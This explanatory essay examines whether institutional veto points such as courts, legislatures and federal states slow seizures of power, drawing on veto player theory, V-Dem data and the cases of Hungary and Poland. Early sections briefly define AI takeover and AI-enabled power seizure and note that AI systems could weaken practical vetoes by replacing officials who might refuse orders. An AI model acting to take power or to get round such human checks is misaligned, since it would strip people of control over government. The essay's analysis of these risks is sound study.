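# Do Institutional Veto Points Slow the Seizure of Power by AI, or by People Using AI?

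## What is a veto point, and what counts as a seizure of power?

Most constitutions divide the power to govern among several bodies, partly to keep any single person or group from taking all of it. Typically a legislature passes laws, an executive carries them out, courts judge whether both have kept to the constitution, and large changes need the consent of more than one of these bodies. Political scientists use the term *veto player* for a person or body whose agreement the law requires before anything can change, and *veto point* for a stage in a decision at which a veto player can stop it. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds new risks, since a president or a company might use AI systems to take power, or AI systems might take it for themselves. Whether veto points would slow such a seizure depends on what a veto can do and on the kind of seizure.

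Madison made the classic argument for divided power in *Federalist No. 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He assumed that people in office would try to extend their power, and he wanted to set them against each other. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. For this to work, the people who run each branch need both the constitutional means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. A judge who can strike down a decree but doesn't want to is a weak check. Madison also warned that if judges depended on the legislature for their salaries, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". He described government as "administered by men over men", an assumption that may not hold if AI systems gain power.

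### Veto players and the status quo

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory on the requirement of mutual consent. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) starts from the status quo, meaning the policy or rule in force, and counts the decision-makers who must agree to change it. In Greece, ordinary legislation needs only a vote of the single-chamber parliament. In the United States, it needs the House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a presidential veto. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) separates institutional veto players, which the constitution names, from partisan ones, such as the parties in a coalition government. It also counts courts when they interpret the constitution, because a legislature cannot easily overrule them.

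Each veto player agrees to a proposal only if it prefers the proposal to the status quo. The proposals that every veto player prefers make up the *winset* of the status quo. Change is easy when the winset is large and impossible when it is empty. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it. The size of the winset also depends on how far apart the players' preferences are. Two players who want nearly the same thing will agree on more changes than two who want very different things. If the status quo already lies on a line between two players' preferred outcomes, they will agree on no changes, since any step toward one outcome is a step away from the other.

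Some veto players therefore make change no harder. Suppose three parties' policy positions lie on a line, and the two parties at the ends hold vetoes. The middle party will like any change that both of them like, so giving it a veto too blocks nothing more. Tsebelis says the other two have *absorbed* it. A French president whose own side controls parliament is also absorbed. François Mitterrand was not absorbed when he faced a right-wing majority, and he refused to sign the government's ordinances, a kind of decree. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

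A veto applies to a particular procedure, so an actor who can use a different procedure may be able to avoid it. Tsebelis finds the same thing with referendums. A leader who alone decides which question goes to the voters can use a referendum, or the threat of one, to overrule the ordinary veto players if most voters prefer the leader's proposal to the status quo.

Veto players protect a good status quo and a bad one equally well, and Tsebelis does not claim that having more of them makes for better government. He also expects that a presidential system that cannot respond to a crisis may give way to a military regime. If he is right, the vetoes that obstruct a lawful concentration of power may sometimes make an unlawful one more likely.

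### An example with numbers

In this invented example, the executive's power is measured on a scale from 0 to 100 and currently stands at 30. The executive wants 90, the legislature 50 and the court 35. The executive proposes changes, and all three must agree to them. Each accepts only a level closer to its own ideal than 30 is.

A player whose ideal is *x* will accept an increase from the status quo *q* up to 2*x* − *q*, which is as far above *x* as *q* is below it. The limit is 2 × 35 − 30 = 40 for the court and 2 × 50 − 30 = 70 for the legislature. The lowest limit binds, so executive power can rise to 40 at most.

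| Change to the starting position | Court's limit | Legislature's limit | Highest power the executive can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Add a fourth veto player at 60 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Move the legislature to 85 | 40 | none | 40 |
| Move the court to 80 | none | 70 | 70 |
| Move the court to 80 and the legislature to 85 | none | none | 90 |

The fourth player changes nothing because its preference lies within the range that the court and the executive span. Winning over the legislature alone also gains the executive nothing. Winning over the court raises the limit to 70, and winning over both gets the executive everything it wants, even though both bodies still exist and vote. This is an example of *capture*, in which an actor gains control of an institution while its legal form stays in place.

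Absorption is not permanent, however. A fourth player at 45 would also add nothing at the start, since the court already stops everything above 40. But if the executive captured the court and the legislature, that player would hold the limit at 60. A veto player that looks redundant may therefore be worth having in case the others are captured, at least if the executive cannot capture it by the same means.

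Asking for power in small steps does not help the executive in this model. If it first moves from 30 to 35, the court has reached its ideal point and will refuse anything more, whereas a single proposal could have reached almost 40. Gradual seizures of power succeed often enough in practice, so something the model holds fixed must be changing along the way, most obviously the membership of the court and legislature. Gains in power are also hard to reverse in the model, because the executive is itself a veto player. Once power stands at 40, the executive can refuse any proposal to go back to 30.

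### Legal and practical vetoes

The example assumes that an executive will stop when told "no". A *legal veto* is the power to withhold consent that the law requires. A *practical veto* is the power to stop an act by refusing to carry it out. A supreme court holds a legal veto over an unconstitutional decree, and the police officers who would have to enforce the decree hold a practical one.

Formal veto powers and officials' ability to refuse orders can each exist without the other. Tax officials can stall under a dictator who has abolished parliament, and a parliament can keep all its formal powers while the ministries ignore its votes. More often the two depend on each other. A court commands no troops, so its ruling restrains a president only if enough officials and soldiers act on it. Officials who want to refuse an order probably find it easier when a court has declared the order unlawful,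 because each can then expect others to refuse too.

Tsebelis's theory is about legal vetoes. He mentions army officers as possible veto players but leaves them out of his main analysis because they are not veto players in every political system. This omission matters a good deal for AI, because an AI system can weaken a practical veto just by doing the work of the people who might have refused, even if it has no seat in parliament.

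Vetoes of either kind can affect a seizure of power in four ways:

- They *deter* it if the would-be seizer expects to fail and never tries.
- They *delay* it if the attempt takes longer than it otherwise would.
- They *block* it if the attempt fails.
- They *reverse* it if the attempt succeeds for a time and others then undo it.

These effects leave different amounts of evidence, and deterrence leaves almost none. A country with strong courts may have had no attempted coups because of the courts or because no general wanted to seize power. The value of a delay depends on what other people can do with the time. Delay can matter a lot when a deadline is near. Tsebelis notes that Britain's House of Lords, which he classes as having no veto, has killed bills by holding them up until an election. A veto that can block a seizure may do nothing to reverse one that has succeeded, because the person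 who took power may now control the veto.

### Kinds of seizure

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) classifies the ways democracies weaken according to who acts and how. It defines a *coup* as an illegal attempt by the military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. Bermeo calls a coup whose leaders promise early elections a promissory coup. Promissory coups made up 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 percent afterwards. Most of these promises have had little result.

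In a *self-coup*, a freely elected chief executive suspends the constitution outright and takes extra power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counts five self-coups in democracies during the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

*Executive aggrandizement* has become the more common route. An elected leader weakens the checks on the office one by one, through laws, court rulings, referendums or new constitutions, and can therefore claim a democratic mandate for each step. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters approved President Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly in 2007. The assembly then forced Congress into permanent recess and took over its legislative work. Congress thus stopped being a veto player, which is close to Tsebelis's point about referendums.

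The types of seizure differ in what they need from other people. Executive aggrandizement needs votes, signatures and rulings, so legal vetoes can in principle stop it. A coup or self-coup breaks the rules that give those vetoes their force. Its plotters need obedience far more than consent, so the vetoes that matter most against them are practical, such as refusals to follow orders. "Seizure" is an odd word for aggrandizement, which may take ten years and a series of lawful votes, but it can leave a leader with much the same power as a coup.

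AI adds three further possibilities. In an *AI-enabled power seizure*, a person or small group uses AI to take power without legitimate authority, whether by a coup, a self-coup or a slower route. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems take power for ends that no human gave them. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without anyone seizing power. It is hard to say where a veto would apply in this last case, because nobody would need to propose ending human influence.

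### How researchers measure checks and their loss

Much of the evidence on whether checks protect democracy comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but whether it does so in practice is a matter of judgement. For such questions, V-Dem typically asks five experts about each country and year. A statistical model combines their ratings, giving more weight to experts who appear reliable and adjusting for those who rate more harshly or generously than others. It produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty.

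In its current data, V-Dem (2026) builds the index of *judicial constraints on the executive* from five ratings: whether the executive respects the constitution, whether the government complies with the high court, whether it complies with the judiciary in general, how independent the high court is, and how independent the lower courts are. The index of *legislative constraints* uses four, covering questioning of officials, investigations in practice, oversight of the executive, and the position of opposition parties in the legislature. These ratings cover much more than the text of the constitution, but neither index rates whether soldiers or civil servants would refuse an unlawful order. A finding about "constraints" in V-Dem's data is therefore mostly about legal vetoes and whether governments respect them.

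V-Dem measures democracy itself in several ways. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elected officials, clean elections, suffrage, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The Liberal Democracy Index combines it with a liberal component, made up of the two constraints indices and a measure of equality before the law and individual liberty. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give the formula, where *E* is the electoral index and *L* the liberal component, each running from 0 to 1:

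Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 *E*^1.585 + 0.25 *L* + 0.5 *E*^1.585 × *L*

They chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component scores 0.5 overall. The last term gives checks more weight where elections are better. Judicial and legislative constraints are part of the Liberal Democracy Index, so a study that tests whether they protect democracy by using them to explain changes in that index is partly comparing the constraints with themselves.

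Counting *autocratization episodes* largely avoids the trap, because V-Dem identifies them from the electoral index alone. An episode is counted when yearly falls of more than 0.01 add up to more than 0.1 within several years (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*, 2026). Smaller movements may be noise. Episodes can begin in autocracies as well as democracies. By this standard, 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The 2025 figure may still rise, because recent declines may not yet have passed the threshold.

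The drawback is that counting episodes can miss damage to the checks themselves. For example, if a country's liberal component dropped from 0.9 to 0.6 while its elections and freedom of expression held up, keeping its electoral score at 0.8, its Liberal Democracy Index would fall by about 0.18, but no episode would begin.

In the United States in 2025, the two kinds of measure moved at different speeds. According to Nord and colleagues, legislative constraints lost a third of their value in one year and reached their lowest point in over a century, while the strictly electoral components stayed stable. They still class the country as autocratizing, probably because freedom of expression, which enters the electoral index, also fell. They find only six one-year falls in the Liberal Democracy Index anywhere since 2000 that were larger than the US one. Five were military coups and one was a self-coup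 in Tunisia, so aggrandizement by an elected leader is not always slow. The exact size of the fall in legislative constraints should be treated with some caution, because V-Dem's codebook for its 2025 release lists that index among the variables for which its statistical model had trouble producing stable estimates.

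## Do countries with stronger checks and balances lose democracy less often?

Most of the evidence suggests that democracies with established independent courts and firm constitutional limits on their leaders break down less often than others. The link is clearest for coups and violent collapse. It is much less certain for executive aggrandizement, and researchers disagree about whether any single institution prevents that.

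### Courts and constitutional limits

*Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding* (Gibler and Randazzo, 2011) compared 163 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found fewer moves toward authoritarian rule where an independent judiciary was well established. Newly formed courts were associated with more regime collapses. Gibler and Randazzo take this as a sign that courts need time to become useful, but it may instead be that countries tend to set up new courts during upheavals, when any regime is more likely to fall. Established courts were also associated with fewer collapses of dictatorships, so part of the correlation may reflect general political stability rather than a special protection for democracy.

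In *Safeguarding Democracy*, Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) distinguished three kinds of power-sharing. *Inclusive* arrangements guarantee several groups a place in government, for example through reserved offices or a minority veto. *Dispersive* arrangements give powers to regions, as federalism does. *Constraining* arrangements limit what anyone in power may do, through measures such as judicial review, secure tenure for judges, protection of religious freedom and a ban on soldiers sitting in the legislature.

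Graham and colleagues built an index of each type from 19 indicators, most of them formal legal rules. They used the indices to predict whether a democratic country would still be a democracy five years later. Their definition of democracy depends only on elections and the right to vote, so it avoids the overlap with checks that complicates V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index.

The study covers the world's democracies from 1975 to 2015, when 37 of them broke down. On average, a democracy had a 95.1 percent chance of surviving the next five years. If its constraining institutions were one standard deviation stronger, the chance rose to 97.5 percent, which cuts the risk of breakdown by about half. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between a middling country and one that outscores five-sixths of the others. The effect held in ten groups of democracies that face particular danger, such as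 poor, new or ethnically divided ones.

Inclusive and dispersive arrangements made no statistically significant difference across the whole sample, so the estimates could easily be due to chance. But in democracies that had come out of a civil war within the past ten years, moving from a low to a high level of inclusive power-sharing raised five-year survival by 8.3 percent. The same move in dispersive power-sharing lowered it by 19.7 percent, perhaps because it gave regional leaders the means to fight the central government or break away.

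The regressions also included a standard measure of how far legislatures constrain the executive, which had no effect. Graham and colleagues infer that particular limits on power, rather than veto players in general, protect democracy.

They also separated breakdowns by cause. Constraining institutions protected against military coups and violent protest. Their estimated effect on self-coups and abuse of power by incumbents was also protective, but not statistically significant. Inclusive institutions did protect against incumbents. In these data, rivals inside the government seem to have been a bigger obstacle to sitting leaders than judges outside it. Splitting 37 breakdowns by cause leaves few of each kind, so the contrast is only suggestive.

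*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) examines separately whether a democracy avoids an autocratization episode and whether a democracy already in one escapes breakdown. It counts 96 episodes in democracies between 1900 and 2019. In an average year, about 98 percent of the democracies that were not already declining stayed out of an episode. If that rate held constant, a democracy would have only about an even chance of going thirty years without one.

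Of the 84 episodes of democratic decline that had ended, only 19 (23 percent) stopped short of breakdown. Democracies with stronger judicial constraints were less likely to start declining and, once in decline, less likely to break down, after adjustments for national income, past experience of democracy, coups and the level of democracy in the region. Legislative constraints were not significantly associated with either outcome. The strength of the courts made little difference to the yearly chance of avoiding decline, because even democracies with middling courts rarely start to decline in any given year. It made a much larger difference to the chance of avoiding breakdown among countries already in decline.

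A V-Dem policy brief from January 2025 updated the count to 99 episodes in democracies from 1900 to 2023, 64 of which began in 1994 or later. Of the 49 recent episodes with a known outcome, 41 (84 percent) ended in breakdown. Over the whole period, only nine avoided breakdown, compared with the 19 that Boese and colleagues had counted. V-Dem recalculates its scores for all past years with each annual release, as Nord and colleagues explain, so a country near a threshold can change category. The "one in five survives" figure is therefore rough, and it is too high by the newer count.

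Since 1994, democracy has returned soon after 54 percent of breakdowns. Both this figure and the 84 percent are relevant to how often seizures of power last.

### Pairing declining democracies with similar ones

*Autocratic Counterfactuals* (van Lit 2026) compares pairs of similar countries in which democracy declined in one but not the other. It starts from 50 episodes of decline led by incumbents, all of which began in democracies between 1990 and 2021. Each of its 21 tests isolates one factor, such as judicial constraints or political polarization, by matching countries on related factors but leaving that one free to differ. If strong courts prevent decline, courts should be stronger in the stable countries than in the declining ones.

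One test concerns whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice. For Hungary, whose decline began in 2006 by V-Dem's measure, the matching goes as follows:

1. Keep only candidates from the same region, here Eastern Europe.
2. Remove Hungary itself, in every year.
3. Compare the remaining countries, year by year, with Hungary in 2005, the last year before the decline. The comparison uses three other aspects of oversight: questioning of officials, the position of opposition parties, and oversight by bodies such as an ombudsman. Remove any candidate that lies more than 0.1 away on scales from 0 to 1.
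4. Add the preceding year to each candidate, so that the comparison covers two years.
5. Remove any candidate that was not an electoral democracy in both years.
6. Calculate each candidate's distance from Hungary. For each year this is the square root of the summed squared differences on the three measures, and the total adds the two years together.
7. Choose the candidate with the smallest total.

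The best match for Hungary in 2004 and 2005 is Albania in 2013 and 2014. Matches can come from any years since 1990. They are far from perfect. The total distance averaged 0.103 across all the tests, slightly above the limit of 0.1, and in the worst test 28 of 41 matches exceeded that limit.

Van Lit used the pairs to estimate how each factor changed the odds of decline, in six versions of the statistical model. He counted a factor as protective only if it significantly lowered the odds across the versions. No formal institution met this standard. Stronger judicial constraints were associated with lower odds of decline, but the estimate was not significant. Stronger legislative constraints were associated with higher odds in all six versions, but these estimates were not significant either.

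Only one factor passed: ideological polarization, the extent to which differences of opinion on major issues lead to clashes in society. Less polarized countries were less likely to decline. Of the other factors, women's freedom to take part in civil society organizations came closest, with a significant effect in two of six versions.

The polarization estimates range from −16.89 (standard error 7.38) to −21.79 (standard error 10.01). They give the change in the log odds of decline for a move across the entire scale, from most to least polarized. If a country were less polarized by a tenth of the scale, the estimate of −16.89 implies that its odds of decline would be about 82 percent lower (e^(−1.689) ≈ 0.18), with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 96 percent lower.

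The result could also be due to chance. If none of the 21 factors had any real effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significantly protective would be 1 − 0.975^21, or about 41 percent. Agreement across six versions of the model is only a little reassuring, because all six use the same pairs of countries.

Another limitation is that van Lit matched countries only on related factors, to keep the pairs close. His polarization test pairs countries with similar public support for democracy and similar hostility between political camps, but does not match them on courts or legislatures. The less polarized countries may have had stronger courts too. His adjustments for income, population and, in some versions, the level of electoral democracy would remove only part of that difference.

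He describes the result as evidence for "democratic pluralism", but that seems a stretch. The top of V-Dem's scale describes a society that generally agrees on its direction, which isn't what most people mean by pluralism.

The failure to find an effect of courts is weak evidence that they have none. The number of usable pairs ranged from 28 to 48, depending on the test. In a simplified example with 48 pairs, every country's courts are rated either strong or weak, and half the pairs provide no information because both countries have the same rating. Among the other 24, the stable country would need to have the stronger courts in at least 18 for the result to be significant. Such a test would detect an effect only about 26 percent of the time if strong courts halved the odds of decline, and 81 percent of the time if they cut the odds to a quarter. Van Lit's scores are finer than a yes-or-no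 rating, which helps somewhat, but he too warns that finding no effect doesn't show there is none.

These objections do not undermine his narrower claim that nobody has shown any one institution to be a reliable barrier. That claim also fits Tsebelis's idea of absorption, since a court or legislature may be a serious obstacle in one country but no obstacle in another where its members side with the leader. The average effect across such cases could be close to zero even if particular combinations of institutions work well, and Van Lit did not test combinations.

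Van Lit's findings probably differ from those of earlier studies partly because the studies count different events. Graham and colleagues found that constraining institutions protect against coups and violent protest, both of which van Lit leaves out. For incumbents, neither study finds a significant effect of constitutional limits. Boese and colleagues find that courts help, but the episodes they study go back to 1900 and include democratic declines that incumbents did not lead.

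### Federalism and who controls the states

Madison expected state and national governments to check each other, in addition to the checks within each. *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak, 2024) found no systematic relationship between federalism and backsliding in 105 democracies between 1974 and 2021.

| | Federal | Unitary |
|---|---|---|
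| Democracies | 18 | 87 |
| Number that backslid | 4 (22%) | 17 (20%) |
| Share of backsliders that fell into autocracy | 50% | 53% |

Backsliding was, if anything, faster and deeper in the federal countries, but there were only four of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Kaufman and colleagues also tested measures of regional authority, and these did not predict backsliding either.

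They argue that federalism protects democracy only under two conditions. First, the states must control things a would-be autocrat needs, such as elections, courts and police. Second, enough states must have governments willing to use those powers against the national leader, whether those governments are run by the opposition or by an independent part of the ruling party.

The United States met both conditions in 2020. State governments ran the presidential election, and Republicans fully controlled only 22 of them, which together held 219 of the 270 electoral votes needed to win. Even in Georgia, a Republican official refused President Donald Trump's request to "find" the votes that would reverse his defeat. By the end of the year Trump and his allies had filed 62 lawsuits over the election and lost 61, most of them in state courts.

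In Brazil, allies of President Jair Bolsonaro won 13 of the 27 governorships in 2018, and some prominent ones later broke with him. Brazilian governors command the state military police, and 25 of them signed a pledge in 2021 to keep those forces within constitutional limits. A national court ran the elections, so Brazil met the first condition less fully than the United States did. In Venezuela and India, the states had less money and weaker legal powers, and both countries became autocracies by Kaufman and colleagues' measure.

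State governments in these cases did more than withhold consent. They count votes and command police, so they hold practical vetoes as well as legal ones. According to Nord and colleagues, the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025 after more than 50 years, but its elections held up. The states' practical vetoes may help explain why the elections held up, since American elections depend heavily on what the states do.

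Still, a comparison of four countries cannot establish much. The United States and Brazil differ from Venezuela and India in many ways besides the strength of their states. The comparison also includes only federal countries that backslid, so it cannot show whether strong states discouraged leaders elsewhere from trying.

In *The Subnational Roots of Democratic Stability*, Michel (2024) used election results from 84 democracies between 1990 and 2021 to track who held regional and local office, whatever the constitution said about federalism. After opposition parties gained regional or local governments, legislatures increased their oversight of the national executive, but courts did not. Greater opposition control was also associated with fewer violations of the constitution by the executive. Both findings held when Michel excluded federal countries and when he excluded countries with a second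 legislative chamber, so they do not depend on states having their own seats in the national parliament.

Michel argues that a governorship or a mayor's office gives an opposition party a budget, jobs to fill and public attention. These help it win later national elections, and the prospect of winning encourages its members of parliament to stand up to the government. Opposition governors and mayors also make it harder for a president to turn the state against opponents, because the president's party does not control all of it.

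He tested the electoral part of this by comparing opposition parties that had narrowly won a regional executive office with ones that had narrowly lost, across 18 Latin American democracies. Parties in such close races should be similar in most other ways. In the next national legislative election, the narrow winners' vote shares were 12 to 17 percentage points higher than the narrow losers'.

That is good evidence for one step in the argument. The finding about oversight is based on changes within countries over time, which are harder to interpret because a president who is becoming unpopular may both lose local elections and face a bolder legislature, even if neither causes the other.

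Michel's findings and those of Kaufman and colleagues can both be right. Federalism is a constitutional rule that rarely changes, while control of regional offices can change at every election. A governor who wants what the president wants adds no further check (Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed"), so an average over all federal countries mixes regional governments that resist with ones that go along. A unitary country with many opposition mayors may check its leader better than a federation in which the president's party holds every governorship. The two studies also measure different outcomes. More oversight and fewer constitutional violations should help a democracy survive, but a country can have both for a while and still lose its democracy.

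### Why the correlations may mislead

Studies that look only at attempted takeovers miss the attempts that strong courts deter. For example, leaders might attempt takeovers in 10 of 100 democracies with strong courts and 30 of 100 with weak courts. If 80 percent of attempts succeed in both groups, 8 democracies with strong courts fall, compared with 24 with weak courts. A study of the attempts alone would find equal success rates and wrongly conclude that courts make no difference.

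Counting all democracies avoids that mistake, but it still doesn't show whether checks deterred leaders from seizing power or the leaders were never tempted to. Van Lit compares a country where the temptation never arose to a driver who wears no seatbelt and has never had an accident. Records of individual attacks on institutions, including failed ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

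Selection also affects the evidence on what happens after decline begins. A leader who takes on strong courts may be unusually determined or popular, so those courts would face harder cases than weak courts and look less effective than they are. Boese and colleagues try to correct for this by jointly estimating the chances of entering an episode of decline and of surviving it. This requires a factor that affects entry but not survival, and they use a country's number of past episodes and the trends in other democracies. The number of past episodes is a doubtful choice, because a country that has declined several times may well have weaker defences the next time.

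Reverse causation pushes the estimates in the other direction. A leader who plans to stay in power may weaken the courts before restricting elections or free expression, and V-Dem dates an episode only from the decline in its electoral index. Weak courts would then predict breakdown partly because they are an early stage of it. Boese and colleagues use court scores from the previous year, which does little to remove this problem if the leader began weakening the courts three years earlier. Graham and colleagues use a five-year gap, and they measure formal rules, which usually take longer to change than the behaviour of judges.

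Institutions can also be measured too early. Van Lit's matching for Hungary uses the institutions of 2004 and 2005, but Viktor Orbán, whom most accounts blame for the country's democratic decline, did not return to office until 2010. The Hungarian comparison therefore uses institutions from well before the main attack on them.

Political competition may also protect both courts and democracy. *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence* (Gibler, Randazzo and Reid) studied about 145 countries over 40 years and found that judicial independence depends on political competition, ethnic divisions and the type of regime. Parties that expect to lose office some day have a reason to want courts that will treat them fairly afterwards. Close competition might therefore keep the courts independent and the democracy alive, in which case comparisons between countries would overstate how much the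 courts protect democracy.

The debate over presidential systems has a similar problem. Several studies found that presidential systems break down more often than parliamentary ones. *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020) cites critics who reply that countries with a history of military rule or instability were more likely to adopt presidentialism in the first place.

Graham and colleagues tried to account for such hidden causes by predicting each country's constraining institutions from its legal tradition, colonial history and historical state capacity. They found that the predicted part alone was associated with democratic survival. This helps only if those older conditions affect democracy solely through constraining institutions. Colonial rule also shaped armies, economies and ethnic relations, so the assumption is hard to accept in full.

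Researchers also disagree about the expert ratings. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that indicators requiring little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have grown more pessimistic and rated countries more harshly. V-Dem researchers replied that such indicators miss subtler damage and that they had checked for growing bias in the ratings and found little sign of it.

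An expert who thinks a country is in trouble may rate both its courts and its elections lower, and the two scores would then move together for that reason alone. For the link between courts and survival, this would matter more than a general rise in pessimism, which would affect most countries. Van Lit's polarization result is open to the same objection. The results of Graham and colleagues are much less exposed to it, because they use written rules and a yes-or-no measure of democracy.

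Studies of attempts understate the effect of checks because they miss the attempts that checks deter, while the broader studies probably overstate it because of reverse causation and common causes. Graham and colleagues' finding on constitutional limits is the most robust, and it is strongest for coups and violent protest.

### Onset and speed

A lower yearly risk of breakdown delays the loss of democracy on average, but it does not mean that a seizure already under way will take longer. In the figures from Graham and colleagues, stronger constraining institutions cut the yearly risk of breakdown from about 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. If those risks stayed constant, the average wait for a breakdown would double from about 100 years to about 200. In either case, the breakdown itself could take a week or ten years. Of these studies, only the one by Kaufman and colleagues tested an institution's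 effect on speed, and it covered federalism, not courts or legislatures.

The length of an episode of decline matters mainly because of elections. In the V-Dem brief, successful reversals came on average within four to six years of the start of decline, about one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level after an episode lasting more than a decade. This pattern is partly circular, since an episode lasts that long only if nobody has stopped it. But a court that delays a leader's plans for a year or two could keep the next election fair enough for the opposition to win. The statistics would still count that country as one where decline began.

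## How do leaders capture the institutions that could stop them?

Comparisons between countries can show that democracy failed despite a strong court, but rarely how the court stopped being an obstacle. Hungary after 2010 and Poland after 2015 help explain how this happens, because their elected governments worked largely through parliament and left a record of laws and appointments. Hungary's ruling party had enough seats to rewrite the constitution, but Poland's did not, so it relied on ordinary laws and on choosing who held office.

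### Hungary from 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election. An electoral rule that gave extra seats to the largest party turned the win into a two-thirds majority, enough to change the constitution. *Rule of law backsliding across regime types* (Kukec, Simon and Stenberg, 2025) traces how Fidesz used that majority.

Some veto players gave way before Fidesz had changed any law. Coalition partners often restrain a prime minister, but Fidesz's only partner, a small Christian Democratic party, had no agenda of its own. Hungary's president can veto bills, and earlier presidents did. But parliament elects the president, so a president who wants a second term has good reason not to obstruct a dominant party. In Tsebelis's terms, Fidesz had absorbed both. It then took these steps:

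- It amended the constitution and then replaced it with a new one, which took effect in January 2012.
- It enlarged the Constitutional Court, appointed four new judges with strong party links, and narrowed the powers of the courts. It also lowered the retirement age for judges, which forced out large numbers of them and let Fidesz choose their successors.
- It shrank parliament, redrew the electoral districts in its own favour, and changed voting laws to tilt the electorate its way.
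- It set up a parliamentary committee, under its own control, with wide powers to rewrite what other committees had decided. Twice during the COVID-19 pandemic, parliament gave Orbán the right to rule by decree for several months.

The two-thirds majority made the other steps much easier. Judges can strike down a law that conflicts with the constitution, but this veto is weak against a party that can change the constitution. The new appointments then made the judges less likely to want to object. The simple model of veto players leaves out such changes in membership.

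Kukec and colleagues judged in 2025 that these changes made it nearly impossible for the opposition to remove Fidesz. Voters removed it on April 12, 2026, and Orbán conceded defeat (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, *Hungary election*, 2026). Tisza, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, won with 53.18 percent of the party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary election 2026*, 2026).

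Fidesz had reshaped the electoral system to help itself, but the system greatly enlarged its opponent Tisza's victory. Tisza won 96 of the 106 single-member constituencies, according to D&T's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026). If the three parties in parliament had shared the seats in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have had about 109, well short of the 133 needed for the constitutional majority that gave it the power to undo Fidesz's work.

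Magyar's government used that power quickly. In June it amended the constitution to limit prime ministers to eight years in office, counting years already served, which in practice bars Orbán from returning to the post. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by a Warsaw research institute, calls the amendment a first symbolic step in dismantling what Fidesz had built. Magyar also moved to dismiss the state president, Tamás Sulyok, and the head of the Constitutional Court, Péter Polt. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considered their dismissal dangerous but necessary. In August, OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026) attributed the speed of the changes to the constitutional majority and high public trust.

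Capture in Hungary therefore lasted a long time but was not permanent. Fidesz had tilted elections without abolishing them, and it had concentrated so much legal power in a two-thirds majority that it lost nearly everything when it lost one election. Because of the same concentration, few legal vetoes restrain Magyar. His government has promised to draft a new constitution over 12 to 18 months and put it to a referendum, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a summary of the transition for democracy campaigners.

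### Poland from 2015 to 2023

The Law and Justice party (PiS) won a majority in Poland's parliament in 2015, but not one large enough to amend the constitution. Poland's president, whom voters elect directly, can veto any bill except the budget. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the lower house, the Sejm, and PiS did not have that many seats either.

But the president was Andrzej Duda, who had belonged to PiS until he won office a few months earlier. He signed most of the party's bills on the courts, often unusually quickly. The outgoing parliament had lawfully chosen three judges for the Constitutional Tribunal, and Duda kept them from taking office. PiS then appointed loyalists to the Tribunal.

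PiS also passed a law that required a two-thirds majority of the Tribunal's judges to strike down legislation. If all 15 judges sat, six could now save a law, instead of eight. Veto points usually make it harder for a government to act, but PiS in effect created them inside the court, which made it harder for the court to stop the government.

Other laws gave the parliamentary majority control of the National Council of the Judiciary, which has a say in choosing and disciplining judges. They also let the justice minister appoint the heads of courts. A loyal speaker controlled parliament's agenda, and PiS had individual members introduce some government bills because members' bills went through a simpler procedure.

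Duda resisted once, in July 2017, when he vetoed legislation to replace all the Supreme Court's judges and bring the National Council under political control. The veto delayed the plan, but within months the PiS majority passed slightly amended versions of the legislation, and he signed them.

The lack of a constitutional majority still limited PiS. Poland's constitution requires proportional elections to the Sejm, so PiS could not have introduced Hungarian-style single-member constituencies by ordinary law. It also never gained control of most big cities. Kukec and colleagues consider local governments the most effective source of resistance in Poland, though a limited one. Warsaw's opposition mayor, for example, led demands that the European Union send money to cities without going through the national government. PiS lost power after the 2023 election. The presidential veto, which had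 barely slowed PiS, then made it harder for the next government to repair the institutions.

### Did Poland's extra veto points slow the decline?

Poland had more legal obstacles than Hungary, but its democracy declined faster on average. Friesen and Riedl's *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* lists the change in V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index under each government. Poland's score fell by 0.40 in eight years, about 0.05 a year. Hungary's fell by 0.44 in 15 years, about 0.03 a year.

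These averages are weak evidence of what the veto points did. Friesen and Riedl find that Hungary's government made most of its attacks on democratic institutions in its first term. Later years, when there was less left to attack, lower the yearly average even though the original capture was no slower. For example, if Hungary had lost 0.30 in the first five years and 0.14 in the next ten, its early rate would have been 0.06 a year, faster than Poland's average. Poland's average stops in 2023 because PiS lost an election, so it doesn't include a similar decade of slower decline.

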